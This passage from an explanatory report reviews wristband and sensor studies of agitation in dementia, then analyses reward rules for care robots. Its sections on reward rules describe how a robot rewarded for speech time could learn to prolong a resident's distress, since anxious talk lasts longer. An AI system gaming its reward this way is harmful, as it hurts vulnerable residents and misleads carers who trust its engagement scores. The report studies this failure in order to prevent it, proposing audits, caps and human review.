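| Skin temperature | Warmth at the wrist | Falls, as blood moves away from the hands | The room, clothing, a hot drink |

Electrodermal activity has a *tonic* level, which drifts over minutes, and *phasic* responses, which are rises lasting a few seconds. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight, controls the sweat glands and speeds up the heart. The parasympathetic system slows the heart when a person is at rest.

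The gaps between heartbeats vary slightly even in someone sitting still. A common measure of this is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. If four gaps last 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences between neighbouring gaps are 40, 30 and 40, and

RMSSD = √((40² + 30² + 40²) ÷ 3) ≈ 37 milliseconds

Higher heart rate variability usually means that the parasympathetic system is more active and the person is more relaxed. People with dementia tend to have lower variability than healthy people of their age, so researchers learn more by comparing a person's readings with their own from other days.

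### Why these signals show arousal better than valence

Emotional states can be placed on a chart where valence runs from unpleasant on the left to pleasant on the right, and arousal runs from low at the bottom to high at the top. Joyful singing goes at the top right and anxious questioning at the top left. Absorbed talk about a garden goes on the right, about halfway up, because an interested person is alert without being worked up. Calm silence goes at the bottom right, and the silence of a resident who has given up on company goes further to the left.

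Electrodermal activity gives a rough idea of how aroused a person is. It could help a robot tell someone who is singing from someone who is sitting quietly, but not from someone who is asking anxious questions. *Singing and music making* (Walker, Crutch and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that linked higher electrodermal activity to fear and disgust, but also to happiness and anticipating something pleasant.

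Psychologists disagree about whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. Walker and colleagues cite one analysis that found considerable differences between anger and fear, although both involve high arousal. They also cite a theorist who argues that emotions have no unique bodily patterns. Even if such patterns exist, one that laboratory equipment can detect on average in healthy adults might not be detectable with a wrist sensor on one 84-year-old. This is another reason to be cautious about the amusement and contentment that researchers inferred from sensor readings in the Dutch nursing homes.

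### Music, puzzles and robots

Walker and colleagues put wristbands on nine people with mild to moderate dementia at a community singing group. They compared the first song with the two minutes before it. Skin conductance rose in all eight people with usable data. Heart rate rose significantly in five of the nine and fell in one. One man's heart rate went from an average of 78 beats a minute to 105, and his skin conductance increased nearly sevenfold.

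A carer who saw only those figures might take them for panic. The researchers interpreted them as enjoyment because the singers kept coming by choice and made positive comments afterwards. The effort of singing could also account for part of the rise in heart rate.

In a second study, the researchers followed six care home residents with advanced dementia. The residents first listened to recorded music, then had weekly live sessions in which musicians played and sang with them and gave them percussion instruments. Electrodermal activity, a sign of arousal, was higher in all six during the opening song of the first live session than during the recorded music. Heart rate was higher in three and lower in three. The slower music often produced more electrodermal activity than the fast music.

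The researchers also watched video of the moments when each person's readings were highest. A familiar melody was playing at many of these moments. At others, a musician was singing to the resident by name, or a staff member was holding the resident's hand. But some peaks came when the person looked disengaged, with closed eyes or no visible response. For one such resident, a rater watching the video had recorded no engagement in the first live session.

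Walker and colleagues suggest that one resident's closed eyes may have been a sign of intense enjoyment. That is possible, and a good reason to keep offering music to people who don't seem to respond. However, one of that resident's peaks in heart rate came while a musician beside them was making a sharp noise on a xylophone, which could have startled them. The researchers did not check what was happening when readings were lowest, so they can't show that familiar music was more common at the peaks than at other times. Some readings are also hard to believe. All six residents were 85 or older, yet one had an average heart rate of 170 beats per minute during the opening song. A sensor error or a heart problem would be a more likely explanation than enjoyment.

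No one reported distress in either study, and the video rater recorded no negative engagement. The studies therefore show that pleasant activities can raise arousal, but not whether distress would have produced different sensor readings.

Similar work with robots has the same limitation. *Electrodermal activity* (Perugia, Rodríguez Martín and colleagues, 2017) used skin conductance and observers' ratings to compare how people with dementia responded to cognitive games and to free play with a robot. Perugia and others later tested how well electrodermal activity and movement data matched the engagement raters had coded from behaviour. *ENGAGE-DEM*, Perugia's doctoral thesis, describes a database of video, electrodermal activity and movement recorded during activities such as jigsaw puzzles. Such data could help a robot judge how absorbed someone is. But puzzles and robot play are both meant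 to be enjoyable, so differences between them are a poor guide to what happens when someone becomes anxious.

### Detecting agitation in Toronto

The best-known attempt to detect agitation with a wristband took place on a specialised dementia unit in Toronto. Iaboni, Spasojevic and colleagues (2022), in *Wearable multimodal sensors for the detection of behavioral and psychological symptoms*, analysed data from 17 residents who wore the wristband during the day for up to eight weeks. Nurses noted when residents became agitated or aggressive, and research staff used video from the corridors and common rooms to correct the start and end times. The researchers then trained a separate model on half of each resident's data to classify every minute as agitated or not, and tested it on the other half.

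The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen agitated minute a higher score than a randomly chosen minute without agitation. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The personal models had a median AUC of 0.87, with a range of 0.64 to 0.95.

Models trained on the other 16 residents did worse than personal models for all but one person. The average gap was 0.28, which would bring a score of 0.87 down to 0.59, not far above guessing. One reason is that the useful signs differed between people. Movement provided most of the ten most informative signs for eight residents, while pulse, electrodermal activity and skin temperature provided most of them for the other nine. A robot with a general model of agitation might therefore be of little use until it had data on the particular resident. Data for a personal model can also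 be very scarce, as half of the residents contributed four days or fewer.

The main problem for a care robot is that Iaboni and colleagues compared agitation with a single category containing every minute without labelled agitation, including rest, walking, apathy and enjoyable company. They say researchers need to separate these states, and they warn that a model relying on movement might classify dancing as agitation.

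A high AUC can hide a complete failure to recognise lively conversation. Suppose such conversation makes up a tenth of a resident's minutes without agitation, and the model can only guess when it compares these with agitated minutes. If it ranks the agitated minute correctly in 91 per cent of the other comparisons, its overall AUC is still

0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87

This case is invented, and the Toronto models may do better. The published figures don't show whether they would, because the researchers did not label conversation.

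The labels may also leave out distressed or repetitive talk, because the three categories were motor agitation, verbal aggression and physical aggression. A woman who asked anxious questions in an ordinary voice might not have fitted any of them, and if nurses didn't flag her questions, the models would have learned to treat those minutes as normal.

### Rare events and high accuracy

Agitation took up 3.4 per cent of the minutes that Iaboni and colleagues analysed, even though they used only days on which it occurred. *Tracking agitation in people living with dementia in a care environment* (2021) describes the wider project's 600 days of recordings from 20 people. In *Undersampling and Cumulative Class Re-decision Methods to Improve Detection of Agitation* (2023), which also uses the Toronto data, the ratio of normal to agitated data is 98.7 to 1.3. A program that labelled everything "normal"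 would be 98.7 per cent accurate on such data but never detect agitation.

*Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*, a pilot study of ten people at another Ontario hospital, reports that its general model reached 98 per cent accuracy using wristband data. The researchers also saw signs of agitation up to six minutes before it began, and that much warning would be valuable to staff. But the accuracy figure is impressive only if agitation was much more common in the test data than in Toronto.

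Small samples can also make a combination of sensors look better than it is. An early Toronto pilot by Khan, Spasojevic and colleagues, *Agitation Detection in People Living with Dementia using Multimodal Sensors*, used 28 days of data from two women aged 80 and 93. Combining movement, electrodermal activity and skin temperature gave an AUC of 0.89 for one-minute periods, compared with 0.71 for the best single sensor. But the data contained only 55 agitated minutes, and 0.89 was the highest of 90 results from different sensors, time periods and algorithms. With five-minute periods, the same combination scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

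*Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence for wearable detection and for personal models as promising but preliminary. That assessment seems fair when the task is to distinguish agitation from the rest of the day.

### Verbal agitation on a Belgian ward

Davidoff, Van Kraaij and colleagues in Leuven looked at verbal agitation separately from restless movement in *Physiological Profiling of Agitation in Dementia* (2024). They studied 30 patients on the psychiatric ward where they also investigated noise and light. They analysed wristband data from the six minutes around each of the nurses' agitation ratings.

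They took into account the time of day, and either movement or room temperature where these could distort a measure. The two kinds of agitation then looked somewhat different:

| Measure | Restless movement | Verbal agitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tonic electrodermal activity | Higher peaks | Higher peaks |
| Phasic electrodermal activity | No significant difference | Higher |
| Heart rate | Higher | No significant difference |
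| Skin temperature | Lower | Not significantly lower, but rising |

The electrodermal result for verbal agitation fits the evidence that pain and discomfort can make people call out or complain. If later studies confirm it, a wristband might help staff notice discomfort in someone who can't describe it. The effects were modest. In the strongest electrodermal result, an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of agitation by about 55 per cent. The researchers tested many signs without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

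Patients varied here too. When agitated, one of the five people with enough data to compare had a far stronger electrodermal response than the others, while another had slightly lower electrodermal activity than usual. The ward also treats unusually severe cases. *Toward Quantification of Agitation in People With Dementia Using Multimodal Sensing* (Davidoff, Van den Bulcke and colleagues, 2022), the plan for the project, cites an estimate that about 1 per cent of people with dementia have behavioural problems this serious. The signs might be weaker in a resident who is only worried about a visit.

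As in Toronto, nobody labelled the times when patients were enjoying a conversation.

### Heart rate variability and "calm" in Québec

In *Data-Driven Virtual Reality Environment Recommendation for Long-Term Care Residents* (November 2026), Reyes-Consuelo, Kiss and Voisin argue that a resident who makes sounds may be engaged and physically relaxed, while one who sits quietly may be tense and withdrawn. Observers therefore need some evidence from the body as well as the voice.

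The researchers gave 21 residents of a care home in Québec 20 virtual reality sessions each, with scenes such as a beach, a forest and the old city. A sensor on the forearm measured pulse and electrodermal activity. A session counted as calm only if it met two conditions:

1. An observer gave the resident a score of 0 for vocal agitation.
2. The resident's RMSSD was at or above her own median across the sessions.

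Physiological measurement can pick out someone who is silent but tense, which makes it an improvement on observing behaviour alone. Observers had scored 65 per cent of the rated sessions as free of vocal agitation, so those scores did little to distinguish good sessions from indifferent ones.

But if a resident makes sounds because she is engaged and an observer mistakes them for mild agitation, the session fails the first condition even if her heart readings suggest she is relaxed. About half of each person's sessions must reach her own median, so a resident who was miserable in all 20 would still pass the second condition in around ten. The researchers acknowledge that "calm" is a working definition, not a validated measure of wellbeing. Calm is also not the same as engagement, since someone thrilled by a song could fail the test.

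The aim was to predict which scene would best calm each resident. In the chosen model, the scene had a borderline effect (p = .045) that was no longer significant with a different threshold for calm. The model ranked pairs of scenes correctly 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Differences between residents mattered much more than differences between scenes.

### Radar and sound in SURREAL

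SURREAL, a study in Basel, will test sensors that require less cooperation from the patient. *Detecting Distress in Cognitively Impaired People to Prevent Suffering* (Boehlke, Buergi and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan, but there are no results yet. The study will include 30 palliative care patients who can't reliably call for help because of cognitive impairment, though not all will have dementia. A radar unit on the ceiling will measure movement and breathing without taking pictures. A wearable light sensor will measure pulse, and a microphone by the bed will pick up sounds such as moans and gasps.

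About once an hour, a nurse or doctor will record whether the patient is in distress from pain, breathlessness, anxiety, nausea or agitation. The researchers will compare the ten minutes before each record of distress with the ten minutes before each record of no distress. They will look at six signs: breathing rate, movement, heart rate, heart rate variability, loudness, and whether the sound energy is mostly at high or low frequencies.

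They do not expect any one sign to be conclusive. An earlier study they cite found that heart rate and breathing rate differed by only 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations between stressful and other conditions. If heart rate followed a bell curve in both conditions, a difference of 0.25 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.57, so a robot relying on heart rate alone would do little better than guess.

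SURREAL improves on the Toronto comparison in one way, because the researchers plan to divide the times without distress into sleep or rest, quiet wakefulness and active wakefulness where they can. This could show whether an apparent sign of distress is only a sign of being awake. But to protect privacy, they will not analyse what anyone says, and staff will not record distress or its absence while visitors are in the room. Those rules are reasonable for people near the end of life, but they leave out the times when a patient is most likely to be enjoying a conversation.

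### Movement, medicines and refusal

A wristband on a busy ward often produces no usable data. On the Belgian ward, about 72% of agitation ratings had a wristband recording, and only about 31% had a usable heart rate. Davidoff and colleagues attribute the missing recordings to patients not accepting the device. In Québec, pulse data were good in 371 of the 420 planned sessions, probably partly because each session lasted only about 11 minutes, but electrodermal activity was usable in only 218. Reyes-Consuelo and colleagues note that thin, dry skin makes this signal especially prone to gaps in older people.

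Movement causes two problems. When a woman waves her arm, the sensor shifts against her skin and may record a pulse that isn't there. When she walks down the corridor, her heart beats faster because she is walking, even if the sensor works perfectly. Software can discard the false readings and adjust for the effect of walking, though her heart rate may stay high for a while after she sits down. Agitated people are more likely to move about or pull off the device, so data may be missing when staff most need them.

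Illness and medicines can also make these readings misleading. Beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure and heart disease, limit the rise in heart rate, so a frightened person who takes them may have a normal pulse. Some bladder medicines reduce sweating. A pacemaker may set the heart rate regardless of mood. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm common in old age, makes the gaps between beats erratic. Gaps of 620, 910, 700 and 1,000 milliseconds give an RMSSD of about 270 milliseconds, which software that doesn't check the rhythm could misinterpret as a sign of deep relaxation.

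The type of dementia also matters because, as Davidoff and colleagues point out, people with Lewy body dementia often have problems with the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and sweating. Comparing a person's readings with her usual ones helps if her illness and medicines have a steady effect, but less if the effect changes during the day, for example when she takes a tablet at noon and becomes anxious at four. Neither the Toronto models nor the Belgian analysis adjusted for medication.

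People with dementia may not understand why they are wearing a wristband, and a woman who pulls at her sleeve might pull at the wristband too. The Toronto researchers withdrew people who objected to the device and stopped collecting data if someone repeatedly took it off. Staff also removed it at bedtime for charging, so the study has no data on residents calling out at night. Radar avoids the discomfort, but a person who would refuse a wristband can hardly refuse a ceiling sensor she hasn't noticed, so someone else has to decide whether she would have agreed to it.

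### The missing comparison

None of these studies has recordings of both engaged and agitated talk from the same people, which researchers would need to find out whether physiology can separate the two.

| Study | What people labelled | What it recorded of talk |
|---|---|---|
| Iaboni and colleagues | Agitation or aggression; everything else together | Nothing, because the cameras' sound was off |
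| Davidoff and colleagues | Motor and verbal agitation, or neither | Sound levels on the ward |
| Walker and colleagues | Positive and negative engagement in three residents | Audio and video, but with no negative engagement |
| Boehlke and colleagues (planned) | Distress or no distress | Sounds, but not the content of speech |

A suitable study might record a woman with dementia talking happily about her garden on one day and anxiously about her daughter on another. She would need to sit in the same chair and speak for about as long each time, so that movement and effort didn't explain any difference in the sensor readings. Someone who knew her well could label the recordings without seeing the sensor data.

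Researchers can't deliberately frighten a participant, so they would have to wait until she became anxious. The 125 days that Iaboni and colleagues analysed contained only 440 minutes of verbal aggression. The study would also need sound, but the Toronto ethics board had advised switching off the cameras' microphones to protect privacy. Researchers could limit the intrusion by recording one consenting household or a private room instead of a lounge, and by deleting the audio once they had labelled it.

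## Reward rules and safeguards that use these signs

A talkative person's words, voice, face and pulse can all suggest that they are upset, but each of these signs can mislead. A designer could build them into a robot's reward in several ways, few of which have been tested.

| Rule | What the robot earns | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract for distress | Credit for speech, minus a penalty when the software detects distress | With simulated dementia patients; VITA, which adds a score for facial expression, with employees |
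| Withhold credit | Nothing for speech while distress is likely | No known trial |
| Cap | Credit for speech up to a limit in each turn | No known trial |
| Reward uptake | Credit when the person takes up a subject, however briefly | In part, in simulations that give extra credit for relevant replies |
| Judge afterwards | Credit for the person's mood or agitation after the session | Researchers have measured mood this way, but no known care robot has learned from it |

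### Subtracting for distress or withholding credit

Let *s* be the number of seconds a person speaks in a turn, and let *d* be 1 if the software detects distress in that turn and 0 if it doesn't. A reward that subtracts for distress is

R = s − λd

where λ is the size of the penalty. A reward that withholds credit is

R = s × (1 − d)

In the earlier invented example, the robot chooses between calming the woman who is waiting for her daughter and asking about her worry. She talks for 40 seconds when distressed, 20 when engaged and 2 when quiet. Even if the software never makes a mistake, with a penalty of 10 points distressed talk still earns 30 points, more than engaged talk. Asking about the worry earns 16.3 points on average and calming her earns 10.2, so the robot learns to ask about the worry. It would learn to calm her only if the penalty exceeded 34 points, and a designer would need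 to know how long distressed people talk to work that out.

If the robot gets no credit for distressed talk, its length stops mattering. The calming reply then earns 7.2 points and the question 5.8.

Subtracting points for distress can fail in the same way with a published reward. In 2021, Yuan and colleagues tested two rewards on their simulated reminiscence patient, and the second gives 3 points for an irrelevant reply to a difficult prompt. If a patient gives such a reply while upset but not confused, the robot gets 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 points, even if the software recognises her mood correctly, but only 1 if she is calm and silent. Withholding the 3 points for a reply when she is upset would lower the robot's score to −1.

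A huge penalty would also reduce the robot's reward for contented talk, because the detector gives false alarms. With a penalty of 50 points and a detector that wrongly flags one contented turn in ten, the robot loses an average of 5 points per contented turn. It would then score lower with someone who usually gives two-second replies than with no one at all.

Withholding credit also has drawbacks. The robot gets no immediate reward for comforting someone who is already upset, and no credit for any tearful conversation, even one the person wants to have.

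### When the detector misses distress

Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of distressed turns and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The table gives the average reward for the calming reply, then for the question about the worry. The robot learns to give whichever reply has the higher average reward.

| Rule | Perfect detector | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 11.2 v. 19.8 | 11.2 v. 19.8 |
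| Subtract 10 points | 10.2 v. 16.3 | 9.5 v. 16.4 |
| Cap credit at 20 seconds | 9.2 v. 12.8 | 9.2 v. 12.8 |
| No credit | 7.2 v. 5.8 | 7.3 v. 8.0 |
| No credit, and cap at 20 seconds | 7.2 v. 5.8 | 6.9 v. 6.6 |
| No credit, and subtract 10 points | 6.2 v. 2.3 | 5.6 v. 4.6 |

Withholding credit no longer works on its own, because the robot gets 40 points each time the detector misses distress. The detector would have to catch about 87 per cent of distressed turns for the calming reply to score best. Capping credit at 20 seconds of talk lowers this to about 75 per cent without reducing the reward for engaged talk of the usual length. The cap does not work on its own either, because an upset person still talks more than a quiet one.

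All these figures depend on invented speaking times, and a margin of 0.3 points is too small to rely on. Credit is withheld only when the robot recognises distress, so a cap complements that rule by limiting the reward the robot can earn from distress it misses.

### Rewarding uptake or mood

A reward for uptake would give the robot a point when the person adds something about a subject, regardless of length. The robot would earn a point if a woman said of her daughter, "She's a nurse at the hospital," but nothing if she asked eleven times when her daughter was coming. The simulations from Yuan's group use a similar reward, except that they also give credit for irrelevant replies.

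Someone with severe dementia may be unable to give a relevant reply but may still hum along to a song or point at a photograph, so a designer would need to count those responses as well. A frightened person may also give a relevant reply, for example about icy roads. If the robot's software can identify subjects the person has already raised as worries, the designer could exclude talk about them from the reward.

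Judging the session by the person's mood afterwards comes closest to what relatives want, but one rating has to cover dozens of replies, and many other things affect mood in a care home. Suppose the change in mood on a ten-point scale typically varies by 2 points from session to session, and a better policy improves it by 1 point. A developer would need about 63 sessions with each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. At one session a day, testing both policies with one resident would take about four months, during which her dementia might progress.

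Staff may also fetch the robot when a resident is most distressed, and she might have calmed down without it. Mood ratings are therefore better suited to comparing two versions of a robot, used in random order, than to teaching it which reply to give.

### What to do when the detector flags distress

In planning the SURREAL study of palliative care patients, Boehlke and colleagues assumed that staff would find distress in 10 per cent of their observations. They relied on clinical experience, because nobody had published an estimate for such patients. If 10 per cent of conversational turns are distressed, the detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would produce these results over 1,000 turns:

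| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 distressed turns | 80 | 20 |
| 900 other turns | 90 | 810 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47 per cent, are correct, and the detector misses a fifth of the distressed turns. The share of correct flags also depends on how often the person is distressed. It would be 77 per cent for someone distressed in 30 per cent of turns, but 14 per cent for someone distressed in 2 per cent.

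A flag that is right about half the time is good enough to trigger a gentle response, because a contented person loses little if the robot responds this way by mistake. The robot can slow down, speak warmly and offer a choice, such as carrying on, hearing some music or having a rest. It should probably not tell the person that they sound worried, because that could be patronising or give them something to worry about.

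The same flag is too unreliable for calling staff. At one turn every 30 seconds, the robot would call them about 20 times in an hour of conversation, 11 of them unnecessarily, and care workers would soon stop coming. The robot could instead wait until the detector has flagged three of the last five turns. If the detector's errors were independent, this rule would catch 94 per cent of the five-turn stretches in which the person was distressed, and about 92 per cent of the calls would be justified. But errors tend to persist. A man with a naturally strained voice, for example, might set off the detector every time he spoke. For some events, such as a clear cry for help, the robot should call staff immediately.

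Because the robot misses some distress, staff can't treat its silence as a sign that a resident is well. They would still need to visit her as often as before.

### The trade-off in VITA's rupture detector

When Spitale and colleagues built VITA, the workplace coach, they had to choose between catching more problems and raising fewer false alarms. Its detector looks for "interaction ruptures", moments when someone seems awkward or reacts to the robot's mistake. They trained it on 100 labelled videos, each about ten minutes long, from an earlier workplace study. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of ruptures that the detector catches.

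| Version | Precision | Recall | Caught out of 100 ruptures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and voice combined | 0.81 | 0.53 | 53 | about 12 |
| Voice only | 0.78 | 0.73 | 73 | about 21 |
| Face only | 0.63 | 0.59 | 59 | about 35 |

They chose the combined version for its precision, after a human coach advised them that apologising for a rupture that hadn't happened could do a lot of damage. That may be right for coaching, but the combined version missed 20 more ruptures while avoiding only about 9 false alarms, and precision varied between test rounds by far more than the 0.03 difference between the two versions. A care robot deciding whether to slow down should make the opposite choice, because missing distress is worse than pausing unnecessarily. Precision matters more when the robot is deciding whether to call a nurse.

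The published precision may also be too high for ordinary conversation, because the researchers balanced the data by removing many uneventful moments. If ruptures made up half of the test data but only a tenth of a real conversation, precision would fall from 0.81 to about 0.32.

The detector reported no ruptures in the four-week study. At the error rate in that calculation, it would have raised more than 60 false alarms over the study's roughly 540 turns. It must have responded very differently in live use, so the lack of alarms is weak evidence that every conversation went smoothly. A care company would need to test its detector again in the lounge, with the residents who will use the robot.

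### Safeguards outside the reward

Some protections work better as fixed rules, because a robot cannot learn to trade them for reward. In Yuan and colleagues' 2021 simulation, for example, the robot must offer the patient a choice after two bad rounds. In the one conversation they print in full, the rule took effect after four rounds, when the patient was confused but replying relevantly and in a good mood. She chose a different picture, and the session continued for another 46 rounds. The offer may have been unnecessary, but it did no harm. Nobody has reported testing the rule with real patients.

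Personal baselines have been used more, in VITA and in the Toronto wristband models. Someone who knows the resident should confirm that a care robot's baseline was recorded on ordinary days.

Small studies support scheduled contact by human carers, but not yet by robots. A robot could greet a resident every half hour whether or not she had called, with these greetings excluded from its reward.

Checking for pain and other needs is sensible but has not been tested in any known conversational robot. When the woman asked about her daughter a third time, the robot could answer, then ask whether anything hurt or whether she needed the toilet. It could not rely on her saying no, so if she kept asking, it would send a carer a short note: "Asked about her daughter six times since two o'clock, usually once or twice. Says nothing hurts." The carer would learn more from this than from an alarm, and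 could look at her hip before judging what was wrong.

VITA had a basic form of handover. If its software flagged an employee's remark as inappropriate, for example because it mentioned self-harm, the robot would say "I found your answer very inappropriate", end the session and call the researcher. Calling a person was a good idea, but the wording would be very wrong for a frightened resident. A care robot should stay with her and keep talking calmly until the carer arrives.

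Developers can also stop the robot from learning during use. It would keep the same policy all month while recording its sessions, and a reviewer who knew the residents would decide which sessions to use for the next update. This would prevent a bad afternoon from changing the robot's behaviour the same evening. The reviewer would need to see a random sample of sessions, including short ones. If the software passed on only the longest conversations, it would again be using length as a sign of engagement, which is the error the review should prevent.

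### Auditing a reward with labelled clips

A company could check its reward before the robot learned anything from it. No published audit of this kind is known, but the procedure would be simple:

1. Collect short recordings of the same people when they are calm, engaged and distressed.
2. Ask someone who knows each person to label the clips without seeing the robot's scores.
3. Calculate the reward for each clip from the human labels.
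4. Calculate it again from what the robot's own software detects.
5. Count how often a distressed clip scores higher than an engaged or calm clip of the same person.

Steps 3 and 4 distinguish errors in the reward formula from errors in the robot's perception, as the table shows for three invented clips. The last two columns use the first of Yuan and colleagues' 2021 rewards, for a moderately difficult prompt and a patient who isn't confused.

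| Clip | Reward for seconds of speech | Reward from human labels | Reward if the software takes distress for a neutral mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged: tells a story about her garden | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Distressed: ignores the prompt and asks for her daughter | 40 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| Calm: looks at a photograph in silence | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The speech reward fails regardless of what the software detects. The other formula passes when the labels are correct but fails when the software misses her distress, so the company would need to improve its detector or be more cautious about giving credit.

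The clips should include engaged and distressed talk of equal length, or a detector could pass by treating all long speech as distress. The number of clips also matters, because even if all 30 distressed clips in an audit scored low enough to pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, and higher if the clips came from only a few people. The recordings from the Hyodol doll, some of which listeners labelled as interested or anxious, might be a starting point.

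An audit of clips can show what a robot would count as success, but not what it would do to achieve it or whether its replies would make someone call out more over several weeks.

### Can simulated patients test for the failure?

Researchers can use simulated patients to see how a policy develops over thousands of conversations without upsetting anyone, but the results depend on their assumptions about how people respond. In the shopping simulation by Yuan and colleagues, an angry patient stays angry if the robot does nothing. If the robot encourages her, she has a 5 per cent chance of still being angry at the next step. Encouragement never makes a calm patient angry, and hints or instructions don't affect existing anger.

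In this simulation, no kind of attention can make anger last longer than ignoring the patient would, so a robot's good behavior there doesn't show that it avoids prolonging distress. This simplification may be reasonable for a study of help with shopping.

To test for the failure in a simulation, developers would also need to assume that upset patients talk for longer and that replying to one call makes another more likely. They should first run a robot rewarded only for speech. If that robot did not learn to prolong distress, the simulation would be too easy to be a useful test of other reward rules. If it did, they could vary the assumptions and see which rules failed. They would have good reason to reject a rule that failed, but a rule that passed might still fail in situations they had not thought of.

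Language models can simulate more varied patients. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to play a person with Alzheimer's disease who needs help with tasks such as taking medicine or brushing their teeth. Fourteen people with expertise in dementia care played the carer in 18 sessions and rated the realism of 112 replies. The average rating stayed at about 3.5 to 4 out of 5.

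The experts commented on 20 replies, mostly poor ones. In five of these comments, they said the patient was too compliant and should have shown more refusal, anxiety or resistance. This is a serious weakness for testing distress, because a patient who cheerfully accepts whatever the robot says makes almost any policy look safe. Only one of the 14 experts was a family carer, and the study did not ask people with dementia whether the patient seemed realistic.

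The design also rules out prolonged distressed or repetitive talk. The instructions limit each reply to one to three sentences, so an anxious patient can't talk for much longer than a contented one. Sessions end after at most ten turns, and the model sees only the recent part of the conversation, so the design can't represent a woman who asks the same question eleven times in an hour.

Gangaraju and colleagues plan to make refusal and hesitation more likely. Other researchers could use their method of rating every reply, and ask relatives and care workers to rate a patient who calls out in a lounge. They would still need to observe real people to find out how often a robot's answer leads to another call.

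### Consent from people who cannot give it

The SURREAL study will include only patients whose legal representative has consented in writing. The researchers will put a notice on the door to inform visitors about the microphone. They will keep the ten minutes of audio before each observation and automatically delete the rest. They will encrypt the retained audio and store it for ten years.

A companion robot cannot follow the study's rule against analysing speech, because it has to process words to hold a conversation or notice a repeated question. It could do this on a computer inside the home, as Co-STAR did, and keep only a count of repetitions. But a clip audit needs the original sound. A compromise would be to record a small number of people, with separate consent for the audit, and keep no audio from anyone else. In a lounge, the microphone will also pick up residents and visitors for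 whom no one has given consent.

A relative's signed consent doesn't show whether the woman wants the robot there this afternoon. Staff can watch for refusal, as the Toronto researchers did with their wristbands. If she pushes the robot away or tells it to be quiet, it should stop, even if its software estimates that she is enjoying herself.

### EU rules on emotion recognition

In the European Union, adding a distress detector can bring a robot under stricter rules than adding a speech timer would. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists emotion recognition as banned in workplaces and education since February 2025 and as high-risk elsewhere. Because a care home is also a workplace, a robot that also inferred the emotions of care workers might break the ban, although the overview does not cover this case.

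The law defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) don't treat conversational companions as high-risk in general, but a companion can become high-risk if its maker intends it to infer emotions from someone's voice or a video call. The last two rows of the table are inferences from the definition.

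| What the robot does | Does it count as emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Infers anxiety from tone of voice or heart rate | Yes |
| Registers a smile or a raised voice | Only if it uses this to infer an emotion |
| Detects pain or fatigue | No, because these are physical states |
| Measures how long someone speaks | Probably not |
| Finds a repeated question in a transcript | Probably not, if it uses only the words |

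A detector that responds to both pain and fear would probably count as emotion recognition because it detects fear. A robot that uses one could therefore face more legal duties than a less safe robot that rewards every second of speech. The extra duties have a reason, because the draft describes emotion recognition as intrusive and of doubtful reliability, and the evidence from older people's voices and faces supports the doubts about reliability.

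The duties for high-risk emotion recognition start on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A robot already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company might therefore hesitate to add a distress detector to an older robot in 2028 if the change were large enough to end the exemption.

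Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says they must do so by the first exposure. For residents who forget the explanation, a care home would do well to repeat it at each session and put a plainly worded card beside the robot.
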